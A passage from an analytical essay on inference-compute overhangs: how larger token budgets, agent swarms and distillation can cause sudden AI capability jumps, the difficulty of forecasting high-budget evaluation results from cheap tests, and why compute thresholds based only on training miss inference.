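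Aschenbrenner thought that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to unlock this. In his view, GPT-4 had most of the raw ability and lacked only a few skills, such as correcting errors, making plans and searching through possible solutions. This is a quantitative version of the missing-piece argument. A 2021 study of the board game Hex had found that about 16 times as much inference compute could replace ten times as much training compute. He reasoned that if language models were similar, 10,000 times as much thinking might be equivalent to about 1,000 times as much pre-training, or roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

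He was right about the method, since a modest amount of reinforcement learning taught o1 to use long chains of thought. But the first step was much smaller than the overhang he described. Chains became perhaps 30 times as long, and the gain was worth about ten times as much pre-training compute, not 1,000 times as much. Developers needed roughly two more years and several generations of models to build agents that could work through tens of millions of tokens.

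Those tokens also achieve less than Aschenbrenner's conversion suggests. At 100 tokens a minute, the 30 million tokens needed for The Last Ones would be 5,000 hours of thought, or about two and a half working years, while a human expert needs about 20 hours. Part of the difference is that AISI also counts text the agent rereads, whereas Aschenbrenner counted only thinking. Even so, the overhang he saw in 2024 was real, and developers released it over several steps.

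### Seven times the horizon for twenty times the tokens

AISI measured how the token budget affects each model's time horizon at an 80% success rate on its shorter cybersecurity tasks, the Cyber CTFs. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised this horizon from about two hours to about 14 hours. The horizon of one other recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

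If the horizon grows as a power of the number of tokens, we can find the exponent from the leading models' two results:

horizon ∝ tokens^a

a = log 7 ÷ log 20 ≈ 0.65

A tenfold increase in tokens then makes the horizon about 4.5 times as long. Doubling the horizon takes nearly three times as many tokens, and making it ten times as long takes about 35 times as many (10^(1/0.65)).

Some of this gain comes from finishing long tasks that a small budget would have cut off, as Redwood Research's distinction implies, rather than from deeper thinking. But this effect alone would have produced a larger gain. By AISI's exponents, the tokens a task needs grow as its length to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so 20 times the budget leaves room for tasks 20 to 72 times as long. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so the models failed at many tasks they had enough tokens for. METR expects the same of most current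 tasks. It draws the returns to an agent's spending as flattening sooner than the returns to a person's, though it adds that this could change.

The sevenfold gain is 2.8 doublings, which can be converted into months of ordinary progress. AISI had estimated that horizons on these tasks, measured at 2.5 million tokens, doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. At that rate, the gain from the larger budget equals about 13 months of progress. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the doubling time at the smaller budget has since fallen to 67 to 91 days, so the same gain now equals six to eight months.

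Someone who had tested the leading models only at 2.5 million tokens could therefore see 6 to 13 months of progress in a day because someone else paid for longer runs. Such a jump is a small discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, about the size of the step to reasoning models.

The overhang also seems to be growing. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon at the smaller budget doubles every 79 days, the middle of The Decoder's range, it doubles 4.6 times a year, compared with about 7.4 times at the larger budget. The difference of 2.8 doublings a year accounts for the whole sevenfold gap. This suggests that the ability to use very large budgets improved quickly. Taken literally, the fitted lines also imply that the extra tokens were almost useless to the leading models a year earlier, but they are based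 on too few models to support that conclusion.

The table shows what would happen if the same power law continued. Only the first two horizons are AISI's estimates. The costs assume an invented price of $1 per million tokens and the $120 an hour that Ord used for a human engineer.

| Token budget per task | 80% time horizon | Cost of the tokens | Human cost of a task that long | Tokens as a share of human cost |
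|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | $2.50 | $240 | 1% |
| 50 million | 14 hours | $50 | $1,680 | 3% |
| 1 billion | 98 hours | $1,000 | $11,760 | 9% |
| 20 billion | 686 hours | $20,000 | $82,320 | 24% |

Each row adds the equivalent of another 13 months of progress at the older rate. Even in the last row, the tokens cost less than a quarter of what a person would. If the power law held that far, people could already buy more than two further years of progress on tasks of this kind at an affordable price. The size of the overhang therefore depends mostly on where the curve flattens.

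### Beyond the training budget

A curve can flatten because the model was never trained to deliberate for longer. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought, Tillman (2026) considers a model that used at most 100,000 tokens per task in training. The benefit of more tokens might end at 100,000, or it might continue to a million or a billion. He calls the second case compute extrapolation. The same question arises for a team of agents larger than any used in training.

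To measure it, Tillman needs a figure for the largest amount of compute per task that the model really learned from. The maximum would be misleading. If one training task used 10,000 times as much compute as all the others, the maximum would be 10,000 times higher, although the model can have learned little from a single task. He uses a level N, chosen so that tasks above it account for at most 1% of all training compute. Two numbers then describe what happens beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which the score stops rising. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with those we would expect from the curve below it:

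score at C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Here C is the compute spent on a task, and f is the curve fitted to results below N and extended beyond it. If p is 1, the score continues along f, and if p is 0, it stays flat.

Suppose a model's N is a million tokens. It scores 40 at N, and below N its score rose 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens.

| Tokens per task | No extrapolation | Slope 0.5, ceiling 10 × N | Slope 0.5, ceiling 1,000 × N | Slope 1, ceiling 1,000 × N |
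|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 million | 40 | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| 100 million | 40 | 45 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 billion | 40 | 45 | 55 | 70 |

Suppose developers find a way to raise the ceiling from N to 1,000 times N. Someone who already has enough compute to use a billion tokens per task gains 15 points at once with a slope of 0.5, or 30 points with a slope of 1. The gain is sudden because three tenfold increases in tokens become useful at the same time, even though returns are log-linear before and after the discovery.

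The toy model shows how large such a jump could be. Suppose that nobody could use more than 10 units of inference compute, so deliberation stayed at 0.2 while knowledge and affordable compute kept growing. Output would rise by two points a year and reach 12 in year 6. If someone then removed the ceiling, people could use the 1,000 units they could already afford, and output would jump to 36, a gain equal to 12 years of progress at the old rate. Deliberation is a matter of degree throughout this example, and the jump occurs because knowledge and affordable compute kept growing while the ceiling held deliberation at 0.2.

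Tillman believes that compute extrapolation is recent. He thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 gained nothing from budgets larger than those used in training, and that developers began to master extrapolation only in the twelve months before his November 2026 essay, perhaps only in some fields. Several results are consistent with this. For example, DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate with long chains, and AISI's oldest models plateaued early on FrontierMath. The benefit of a large budget on the Cyber CTFs also seems to have grown mostly within a year.

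These results would look the same if developers had trained newer models on longer tasks. Developers don't publish how much compute they use per training task, so outsiders cannot tell whether 50 million tokens is far beyond a model's N or well within it. If a model has to practise at each new length, developers must pay for longer and longer training runs, and its useful budget will probably grow step by step. If it extrapolates, it may already be able to use budgets that nobody has tried, and progress could come more suddenly.

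Tillman expects ceilings and slopes to improve as models get better at managing their context and as teams of agents grow. He thinks that in many cases there will be no absolute ceiling, or one at a thousand to a million times N. He expects this to be easiest in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress. But so far, the useful budget seems to have risen over several generations of models. If the ceiling rises a little with each release, progress would be fast but without a jump.

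### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known example of inference compute concentrated on one problem is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow governed by these equations could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an unreleased model proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

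OpenAI began work on 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, had been solved. It assigned teams of agents to all the open problems and to some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to answer one of the easier questions, about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result to build on. It also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

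The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. The programmer Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Each agent wrote 13 million tokens on average, or about 41 a second. A single agent writing at that speed would have needed a century to write all 130 billion.

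This fits the description of an overhang well, because OpenAI already had the chips, could reassign them within days, and hardly anyone spends millions of dollars on a single question. For that question, the result was as sudden as it could be.

But more spending was only one of the changes. OpenAI had started training the new model on 28 August, four days before the project began. It called the model's performance a "step change", and it switched the agents to a further trained version during the work. It does not report how far an older model would have got with 10,000 agents, or the new one with 100, on Navier–Stokes. The Euler result suggests that the model mattered a great deal, since fewer than 100 agents settled an open question. Navier–Stokes took up to 176 times as many agent-hours (880,000 against 5,000), and the agents had the Euler proof to start from.

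The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also been working on the problem for almost a year, with much less compute, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. They solved a version of the Euler question before OpenAI did, which OpenAI acknowledges. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, the gain came partly from human ideas as well as from compute. In either case, a small team using publicly available tools was not far behind, so the field as a whole advanced less in those four days than it might appear.

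### Turning costly answers into cheap ones

A developer has to repeat this spending for every new question unless it uses the results for training. A model trained on expensive answers may then give similar answers at the ordinary price. Suppose a developer pays $5 million for 100,000 solutions at $50 each, the price of a 50-million-token run in the table above. If customers then ask the new model a billion questions, the $5 million comes to half a cent per question, compared with $50 for each expensive run.

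Ord calls this inference during training. The simplest form is for a developer to have a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, check them, and add the best to the text used to pre-train the next model. This could make up for a shortage of good training text and allow pre-training to keep growing as before.

He thinks a repeated version could have much larger effects. In the first step, called amplification, the developer gives a model extra inference compute so that it produces better answers than it could give immediately. In the second, called distillation, the developer trains a new model to give answers of that quality without the extra compute. The new model should do better still when given the same extra compute, so the developer can repeat both steps.

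AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, learned this way. Given a board position, its network could immediately suggest moves and estimate who would win. For amplification, the program searched through possible continuations, running the network thousands of times before each move. After every 25,000 games against itself, it trained the network to predict the moves chosen by the search and the results of the games. It started with only the rules of Go. After 36 hours it was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to zero. Its performance levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, or roughly 1,160 rounds.

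By then its rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without any search, the final network still had a rating of 3,055, which is professional strength. Hundreds of rounds had thus turned compute-heavy search into a permanent skill that takes little compute to use. But the network still played far better with search. Under the formula behind these ratings, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

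There is good evidence that distillation works for language models. DeepSeek used R1 to improve V3, a conventional model that does not write a long chain of thought before answering. Yue and colleagues trained a model on a stronger model's reasoning, and it surpassed its base model. Grok-3's results without its reasoning mode may be another example.

Most of this evidence comes from models that learned from a different and stronger model. To improve as AlphaGo Zero did, a model has to learn from its own output when run with more compute, and keep gaining round after round. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no developer had yet been seen to do this successfully with language models, although OpenAI had reportedly trained o3 on many runs of o1. He lists several ways it could fail. The gains might level off after a few rounds, each round might require a larger model or take too long, or the engineering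 might take years. It might also work only in fields such as mathematics and programming. The rules of Go determine who won, but most work has no such test. Where nobody can check answers reliably, distillation would train mistakes into the weights along with skills.

Everything depends on whether the gains from each round hold up. An earlier version of Ord's report, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), suggests a rule of thumb:

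effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pre-training + 0.7 × powers of ten of inference

By this rule, 100 times as much inference compute is worth 1.4 powers of ten of pre-training, or a factor of 25. Suppose that distillation keeps half of this, so the first round improves the distilled model by 0.7 powers of ten. If every later round adds the same amount, four rounds add 2.8 powers of ten, a factor of about 630. At a tenfold improvement a year, that is nearly three years of progress, and a developer that could complete a round every month would make it in four months. But if each round adds only half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed 1.4 powers of ten (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.175 + …), or about 17 months of progress, however many rounds are run. Nobody outside the companies has published measurements that would show which case is more realistic.

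People outside the company could see a jump in either case. The developer pays for the expensive runs privately, over weeks or months. Customers first see the result as a new model at the usual price, without the warning that expensive public demonstrations can give. Ord expects "a more abrupt shock to the world" when a developer releases a model from the top of such a ladder, even if progress up it was steady.

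### How much scarce chips limit a jump

One objection is that an overhang cannot be very large. Under logarithmic returns, each further gain requires several times as much compute as the last, and chips are expensive and mostly in use already. A developer that wants to run its models ten times as long on every task needs ten times as many chips, which take years to build.

This is a strong reply when the gain has to cover many tasks at once. Suppose a company uses half its chips for customers and half for training. If it stopped all training, it could give each customer's task twice as many tokens. With the exponent of 0.65 from the Cyber CTFs, this would make the horizon about 57% longer, which is about three months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time. To give every task 20 times as many tokens, the company would have to turn away nine tenths of its customers' tasks even after it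 had stopped training. The LessWrong essay *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* discusses a "deployment overhang", the fear that the first human-level system could immediately run as an enormous number of copies. The same limit on compute reduces this overhang.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason to take chip supply seriously over longer periods. Its model treats the time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and assumes that algorithms improve as companies invest in compute, so horizons grow in proportion to compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its future compute, models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than under the simple trend. The model assumes that software cannot keep accelerating by itself, so it cannot be evidence against that possibility. AISI's sevenfold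 gain also came from the same trained models, without more training compute. But a developer can use up that reserve only once, after which growth would again depend on chips and better methods.

The reply is much weaker when the extra compute goes to only a few important tasks. A company that handles millions of tasks a day can use 100,000 times the usual compute on one of them with little effect on its other customers. By Ord's rule of thumb, this is equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by 3.5 orders of magnitude, enough to "suddenly operate at the level of a new tier of model" on that task. He adds that a model of GPT-4's generation could probably not have used most of the extra compute, because its performance would have levelled off first. Gains on a few tasks are therefore limited more by these plateaus than by the supply of chips.

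A comment on the LessWrong post *cot scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* suggests that human experience shows where such plateaus lie. If a capable person solves a problem in a month, and a less capable one has failed after 20 years, another 20 years will probably not help. This is plausible for one mind working alone, but less clearly true of 10,000 agents that try different approaches and share what they find, since groups of people regularly solve problems that no member could solve alone.

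Chips are not much of an obstacle to distillation either, because the developer has to produce the compute-intensive answers only once. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 100,000 runs of 50 million tokens each would take at most about 10^24 operations. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26, a hundred times as much, for Grok 4's post-training, the training that follows pre-training. A leading developer could therefore produce a large set of these answers with a small part of its chips. But Ord also notes that Grok 4 does not seem to have improved much from all that computation, so a developer with enough chips to produce the answers may still not know how to use them to make a better model.

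## Can high-budget abilities be forecast from cheap tests?

Scores often rise along a fairly regular curve as inference compute increases, so testers might be able to estimate high-budget scores from low-budget tests. People would then be less surprised by a sudden gain when a model is given more compute.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs* (2026), that safety testers need to project their results to budgets they cannot afford. Safety tests check whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. Brown puts their typical budget at under $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million. He also thinks developers can push inference compute much further than they have. OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and its mathematics olympiad model for hours, while agents in 2026 worked for days or weeks.

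Going from $100 to $10 million takes five tenfold increases in budget, and an error in the estimated gain per increase adds to the forecast error each time. Suppose a model scores 20% at $100, and a tester estimates that each tenfold increase adds 10 points, give or take five. The forecast for $10 million is 70%, with a range from 45% to 95%, assuming the gain per increase stays constant. Time also limits testing. Brown notes that if models can work for months, the only way to be sure how one behaves after a month is to run it for a month.

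Testers can afford to measure part of the range between cheap tests and high budgets directly. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five runs at each of the 71 Cyber CTFs would cost about $3,600. With a budget 1,000 times larger, the same tests would cost $3.6 million for one model on one benchmark. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that compute costs are already straining testers, and that some get far less time with new models before release.

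### Predicting coverage from a few attempts

Forecasting is most advanced for repeated, independent attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual method of fitting a straight line to coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) on logarithmic axes and extending it. The first few attempts mostly show how fast a model solves the easy problems, but coverage after thousands of attempts depends on the hardest ones.

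Their alternative estimates how difficulty varies by assuming that the chance of success per attempt, p, follows a beta distribution across problems. This distribution has two adjustable numbers, α and β, which let the values of p cluster near 0, near 1, in the middle or at both ends. The researchers choose the α and β that best explain how often the model solved each problem, then calculate coverage for any number of attempts. By Schaeffer and colleagues' rule, the share of problems still unsolved after a large number of attempts, k, falls in proportion to k^(−α).

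A thousandfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by 32 if α is 0.5, but by only eight if α is 0.3. Since α depends on how many problems have a p close to zero, Kazdan and colleagues use most of their test attempts on the problems that the model has solved least often. With 10,000 attempts in total, they predicted coverage much more accurately than earlier methods did, when checked against data with 10,000 attempts at every problem.

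Forecasts can be quite accurate when the budget being predicted is not much larger than the one tested. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) used two runs per coding problem to predict the share of problems a model would solve in every one of five runs. Across 16 models, the average error was 2.3 percentage points.

Longer forecasts have a limit that better statistics cannot remove. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that n attempts per problem do not, in general, determine coverage beyond n attempts, however many problems the benchmark contains. A small version of their construction needs only three attempts. On one benchmark, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the other, half the problems have a p of about 0.21 and the rest about 0.79. In both cases, the model solves a quarter of the problems zero times in three attempts, a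 quarter once, a quarter twice and a quarter every time. The results are identical, but the future is not:

| Attempts | Unsolved, even spread | Unsolved, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 30 | 3% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 1% | Less than one in a billion |

Singh and Singh used the *Large Language Monkeys* data, which has 10,000 attempts per problem, to test how well 16 attempts per problem can predict the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. They calculated every share that would be consistent with the results from 16 attempts. In the four cases they examined, the highest possible share was from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts, the range for the two sets of competition mathematics results shrank to about 3%, though this assumes an unlimited supply of similar problems.

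The beta method also made one large error on a set of 127 school mathematics problems, underestimating the share left unsolved after 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. The model had solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and each of the others in more than 20% of attempts, and a smooth curve probably cannot represent such an outlier. The error in coverage was only about 0.2 percentage points, which hardly matters for a mathematics score. It could matter a great deal if the outlier were the one dangerous request that a model almost always refuses.

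A forecast of this kind can still be useful, as Singh and Singh accept, but it relies on an assumption about the hardest problems, which can't be checked with only a few attempts per problem. Without that assumption, the bounds can be very wide. If all we know is that a model fails all ten attempts at 40% of problems, we can conclude only that the share it solves at least once in 100 attempts will be between 60% and 99.99%.

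### Long runs that stop too early

Kazdan and colleagues' method does not apply when each attempt builds on earlier ones, so it cannot be used for an agent that tests and revises its work. There is no established method for these longer runs. In July 2026 AISI listed forecasting from runs that use less compute as an open question and said it was developing methods. It was also working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. AISI mentioned a forthcoming paper on this subject, which appears to be Jorgensen and colleagues' study of smooth curves. Jorgensen and colleagues explain the shape of the average, but they also found that it is hard to predict which additional tasks a new model will solve.

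joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, suggests a practical stopping rule, which is to let the AI spend until its performance levels off or it has cost more than a person would for the same task.

Testers can at least use human working time to recognise when a token budget is too small. By AISI's exponents, a 40-hour task needs 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. If the one-hour task takes a million tokens, a cap of ten million will stop nearly every run of the 40-hour task before it finishes. The tester should record that result as unknown rather than as a failure. The calculation cannot predict whether the model would have succeeded with more tokens.

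Tests with small budgets can also miss an ability entirely. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A straight line through those two results rises 18 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens and reaches zero at about one million. Anyone who stopped testing there would have no successes to extrapolate from. Partial credit helps, because a model that completes more of The Last Ones' 32 steps as its budget grows shows a trend before it finishes them all. But the remaining steps may be harder than the earlier ones.

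Testers also can't rely on older models' curves to predict how newer models will respond to larger budgets. According to AISI, extra budget rarely changed results on cybersecurity tasks until about November 2025, because many models soon got stuck. Newer models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on these tests, proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this ratio should fall at first and then rise, once most of the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest ratio is a sensible choice for a customer, but it can mislead a safety tester. In AISI's example, the small budget uses 40 million tokens per success (2 million ÷ 0.05), and the large one uses up to 167 million (50 million ÷ 0.30). A tester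 who minimised tokens per success would choose the small budget and miss every task that takes a long run.

*EarlyEval* (2026) saves money differently, by predicting partway through a run whether the agent will succeed and stopping the run once the prediction is confident enough. On three agent benchmarks, this cut token use substantially while largely preserving each agent's score and the rankings. However, it predicts how a run would end within its existing budget, not how the agent would do with a larger one.

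### When the method changes

Extrapolation also assumes that people will keep using compute in the same way. Brown's lecture includes an example from before reasoning models. Taking the most common of many answers raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but the benefit levelled off before 100 samples. A forecast based on that plateau would have missed the later gains from long chains of thought. In the *Interaction Scaling* experiment, the best method at the smallest budget was not the best at larger ones.

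Whether a longer budget raises or lowers scores can depend on the information agents receive. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a task in which agents estimate redshifts, which astronomers use to measure the distance of galaxies. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. With no extra information, a longer budget lowered the mean score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because agents went further with a wrong approach. With information about the interface, it raised the mean score from −0.61 to −0.38. With the full protocol, every run matched the reference score, so the budget made no difference.

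The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, which puts AI agents in interactive environments without giving them any rules or goal (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). ARC Prize tests models in two setups. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The table gives results for GPT-6 Astra, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and for its successor, from ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

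| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, for $26,000 | 99.9%, for $19,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard setup, the new model scored about eight points higher than the old one, while changing the setup added 30 points for the new model and 37 for the old one. For GPT-6 Astra, the change also cut the cost by more than a quarter. A tester who extended the standard curve would have looked to higher budgets for gains that were available at a lower one.

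OpenAI had found the same thing in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official setup. When OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol solved all six levels. The standard setup is still useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, but the higher score is the relevant one for judging what a determined user could do.

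### Rules that count only training

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi) gives the two best-known thresholds. The EU's AI Act applies its "systemic risk" tier to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26. Both thresholds are fixed before anyone decides how much compute the model will use at inference. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and matched o1's reported performance.

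Extra inference on a single task would add very little to such a count. At GPT-6 Astra's public price of about $50 per million tokens, $10 million buys 200 billion tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters would perform about 4 × 10^22 operations to generate them, or 1/250 of the EU's threshold.

Ruiloba Portilla nevertheless thinks training thresholds remain workable. Extra inference eventually stopped helping in his data, so he doubts Ord's concern that it could make a model trained with 10^24 operations perform like one trained with 10^27. But his exchange rate between training and inference compute implies that a threshold needs a margin, because a model trained with just under 10^25 operations might match one trained with about 10^26 on some tests if it used 14 to 25 times as many tokens. The margin would have to grow if compute extrapolation improves.

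Better training methods also weaken the thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. The revoked American rule would therefore not have covered most of that year's Claude models. The EU's lower trigger of 10^25 could still apply to many of them, but Kaplan does not say how many fall below it.

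LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The user calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement covers most models, not all, so the most capable ones may have used more.

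OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in pre-training methods. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki lists advances outside pre-training among the things loss does not capture. These advances include reinforcement learning and larger inference budgets.

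Caparelli Piochi proposes regulating inference directly by requiring developers to declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set per call, run dangerous-capability tests at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The EU could add these rules as technical annexes to its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the abstract of *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also calls for updating preparedness frameworks, the developers' own rules for testing and releasing models, to account for realistic high-compute use. Both treat adequate inference budgets as missing from existing rules. Disclosure has advanced somewhat further. In its report on cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that some organisations stated their token, time and cost limits, but that the practice was inconsistent. By July, it described leading providers as adopting better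 reporting.

A declared limit per call would also leave much of the problem unsolved. Caparelli Piochi notes that one agent task can involve hundreds of calls, and that the developer of an openly available model does not control how others run it. Capping each call, or even each agent, would not have limited the total that OpenAI's 10,000 agents wrote on the Navier–Stokes problem.
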